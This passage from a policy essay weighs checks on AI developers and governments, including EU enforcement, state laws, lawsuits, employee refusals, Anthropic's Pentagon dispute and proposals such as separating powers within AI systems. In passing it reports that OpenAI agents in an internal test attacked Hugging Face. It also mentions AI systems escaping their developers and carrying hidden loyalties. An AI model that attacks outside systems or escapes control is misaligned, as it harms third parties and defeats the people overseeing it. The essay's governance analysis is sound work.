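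No other check in the table has forced a leading developer to withdraw a model so fast. Mowshowitz says, though, that the order rested on a misunderstanding and that the whole system was improvised. In June Trump had ordered officials to set up voluntary reviews of advanced models before release. The speed is valuable if a model is helping someone attack a power grid, but dangerous if officials can use it against a company whose politics they dislike. A law could reduce that danger by letting officials act at once but requiring a judge to confirm the order within a few days.

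The European Commission has broader powers with a firmer legal basis. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, require changes and order a developer to withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

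These powers are four months old, so they don't have much of a track record. They also apply mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, while the attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an internal test. A developer could leave the European market and continue training elsewhere, although it would lose many customers. The Commission does not depend on American AI companies, but it answers to governments that want investment and good relations with Washington.

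American states have more modest laws. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and has protected employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount that a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in in less than half an hour. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These laws may expose dangers, but the fines alone would hardly stop a large developer.

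A lawsuit could do more than an evaluation or audit. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, claiming, according to ITPro, that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations, but Bonta's lawyers can ask a court to make the company hand over documents that it could refuse to show an evaluator. If he wins, a judge may be able to order changes that no auditor could impose.

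Bonta also illustrates the ambition Madison relied on. Voters elected him, so neither OpenAI nor the president can dismiss him, and he may gain politically from challenging an unpopular company. The weakness of this check is that a case this large could take years.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also demand documents and sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC's independence from the president is much less certain. In December 2025 the Supreme Court heard a case on whether presidents may dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress meant to be independent. A discussion in Executive Functions, recorded that afternoon, predicted that the court would overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected an FTC commissioner. An official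 whom the president can dismiss has a reason to go easy on the president's friends and to pursue his critics.

### Employees who refuse

Employees without any legal powers can stop a company if enough of them refuse to work. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. The protest led Google to let its contract expire, but other contractors continued the work.

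Employees of AI companies may also have an interest in letting a release go ahead. Many own shares that would lose value if a major release failed, and OpenAI's staff used their power to save Altman's job. Individual employees can still do a lot of good by speaking out. An engineer who shows a regulator a concealed incident report may expose more than a team of evaluators with approved access.

Jordan Fisher, a programmer, argues in *Liberty by Design* that automation will remove this protection. AI developers, where the protection matters most, may lose it earlier than most companies because they are using AI to do their own research.

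### What would restrain a government that controls a developer

Most of these checks are designed for cases where the developer is the danger. If the government took control of a developer, it could decide what evaluators saw and classify what they found. States generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations, and the EU's AI Act does not cover military uses. The president would have no reason to use his powers to stop a project he was directing.

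Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much one company can do. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball explains that Anthropic signed a contract in 2024 for using Claude in classified work. The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 with much the same limits, but a new official later decided they were too onerous. When Anthropic would not drop the limits on surveillance and weapons, the Department of War labelled its product a supply chain risk, which bars the department's contractors from using it in at least some of their work. Mounk points out that the government usually reserves this label for companies like Huawei that the Chinese state effectively controls.

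The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, thinks the government could reasonably have refused to buy on Anthropic's terms, because no army should rely on a supplier that can cut it off during a war over the meaning of "autonomous weapon". But he objects to the government's attempt to destroy the company for refusing to sell on the government's terms.

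Patel also suggests why the threat might backfire. Amazon, Google and other contractors would have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, which may become impossible as AI becomes part of everything they make. Most of them earn far more elsewhere than from the Pentagon, so if they had to choose between Claude and the government, they might give up the government as a customer. This would be a real check, but only while Anthropic's AI was much harder to replace than the government's money. If a rival sold equally good AI without the limits, contractors could switch to it.

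A company that refuses the government is therefore a useful but fragile check. It can decline to supply the AI, and it has a motive to do so if its leaders or customers care enough. But it is not independent, because the government can ruin it. Mowshowitz reported in July that OpenAI was talking about giving away 5% of itself, which he called "tribute". If the government received such a stake, it would also profit from the company it was supposed to regulate.

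The remaining protection comes from Congress, the courts and the voters. They all need to know what the government is doing, which is difficult when the project is secret. Protection would be stronger if Congress and the courts had a right to inspect any AI that the armed forces or police use, before a dispute arises over a particular use.

### Proposals for stronger checks

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with each able to check the others. It argues that AI already makes decisions and shapes opinion on a scale that lawmakers should treat as power. The proposal does not involve giving AI rights or assuming it is conscious.

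The paper proposes both local and central remedies. Communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area after studying its likely effects. An AI system's authority would lapse unless officials periodically renewed it, and people could override its high-stakes decisions. A central, independent body could subpoena evidence and punish violations. The law would bar AI from some decisions altogether, such as criminal sentencing and asylum claims, and the public would own some AI so that the public did not depend entirely on companies.

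The subpoena power would fix the main flaw in today's evaluations, because OpenAI could no longer decide what its examiners saw. Expiry dates would also help, as they would with a president's power to detain people, because permission for a dangerous system would lapse unless its supporters won a vote to renew it.

The local veto is less useful against the worst dangers. A town could refuse to let AI decide who gets housing benefit, which might protect many people from bad decisions. But towns had no chance to refuse before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a local ban would not keep out a system that escaped from its developer.

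The four-way scheme also uses "check" loosely. Its examples of checks on the state include lobbying and regulatory capture (in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates) by enterprises, and misinformation by AI. These limit the state's power but do not protect the public. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that companies or AI may capture new oversight bodies, and that policymakers may mistake a temporary surge in power for a lasting change and so act too early or too late. They suggest agreeing in advance on warning signs that would trigger action, such as a rise in market concentration, but a company would then have a reason to dispute how officials measured concentration.

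In *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, Hamilton Mann (2026), a visiting scholar at Wharton, applies the separation of powers to AI systems themselves. He asks what happens when one algorithm sets its own rules, carries them out and judges whether its results are acceptable, and he wants to separate these powers. For example, a bank might let people set its lending criteria, have one AI system apply them, and send appeals to a reviewer that had no part in the original decision.

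Separating powers within AI systems could catch many mistakes, but only if reviewers can overturn decisions and keep their roles when they do. A bank, for example, must not be able to replace a reviewer who overturns too many of its loan decisions. If one model fills several of the roles, they may all fail together. The main objection is that a single company could still own every part. Separating powers inside OpenAI's systems would not stop OpenAI's executives from changing all of them. Separation would also slow decisions down, which would matter little for a loan but might matter a lot during a cyberattack.

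Fisher, like Hadshar, would give the legislature and the courts their own AI. He thinks new laws are necessary but would not be enough against an executive with superintelligent AI, because people alone could not supervise it fast enough. People would still make the final decisions. He also plans for the worst case, since he wants the design to survive the election of a would-be tyrant.

The plan directly addresses delay, since a court with its own AI might issue an order while it still mattered. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, while the government's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days just to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

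But Fisher's checks might arrive too late. He wants the government to automate and to strengthen oversight at the same time, partly because he fears that China will win if the United States only slows down. An executive can begin buying AI with money it already has, while Congress must agree to equip itself and the courts. If Congress takes two years longer, the executive can use that time to make the new oversight useless. Fisher accepts the need to act before strong AI arrives, but his plan requires the people who now hold power to agree to limit that power.

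Congress may also choose not to look for faults in the executive. In 1972 it set up an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on science, and in 1995 a new majority closed the office to save money. A majority loyal to the president might also shut down a congressional AI that kept finding faults in his administration. If Congress kept the AI but bought it from the president's supplier, capture could be harder to see, since the same hidden loyalty could affect the AIs of both branches. Congress and the courts would do better to use different suppliers from the executive, and to let the opposition party run searches that the majority could not block.
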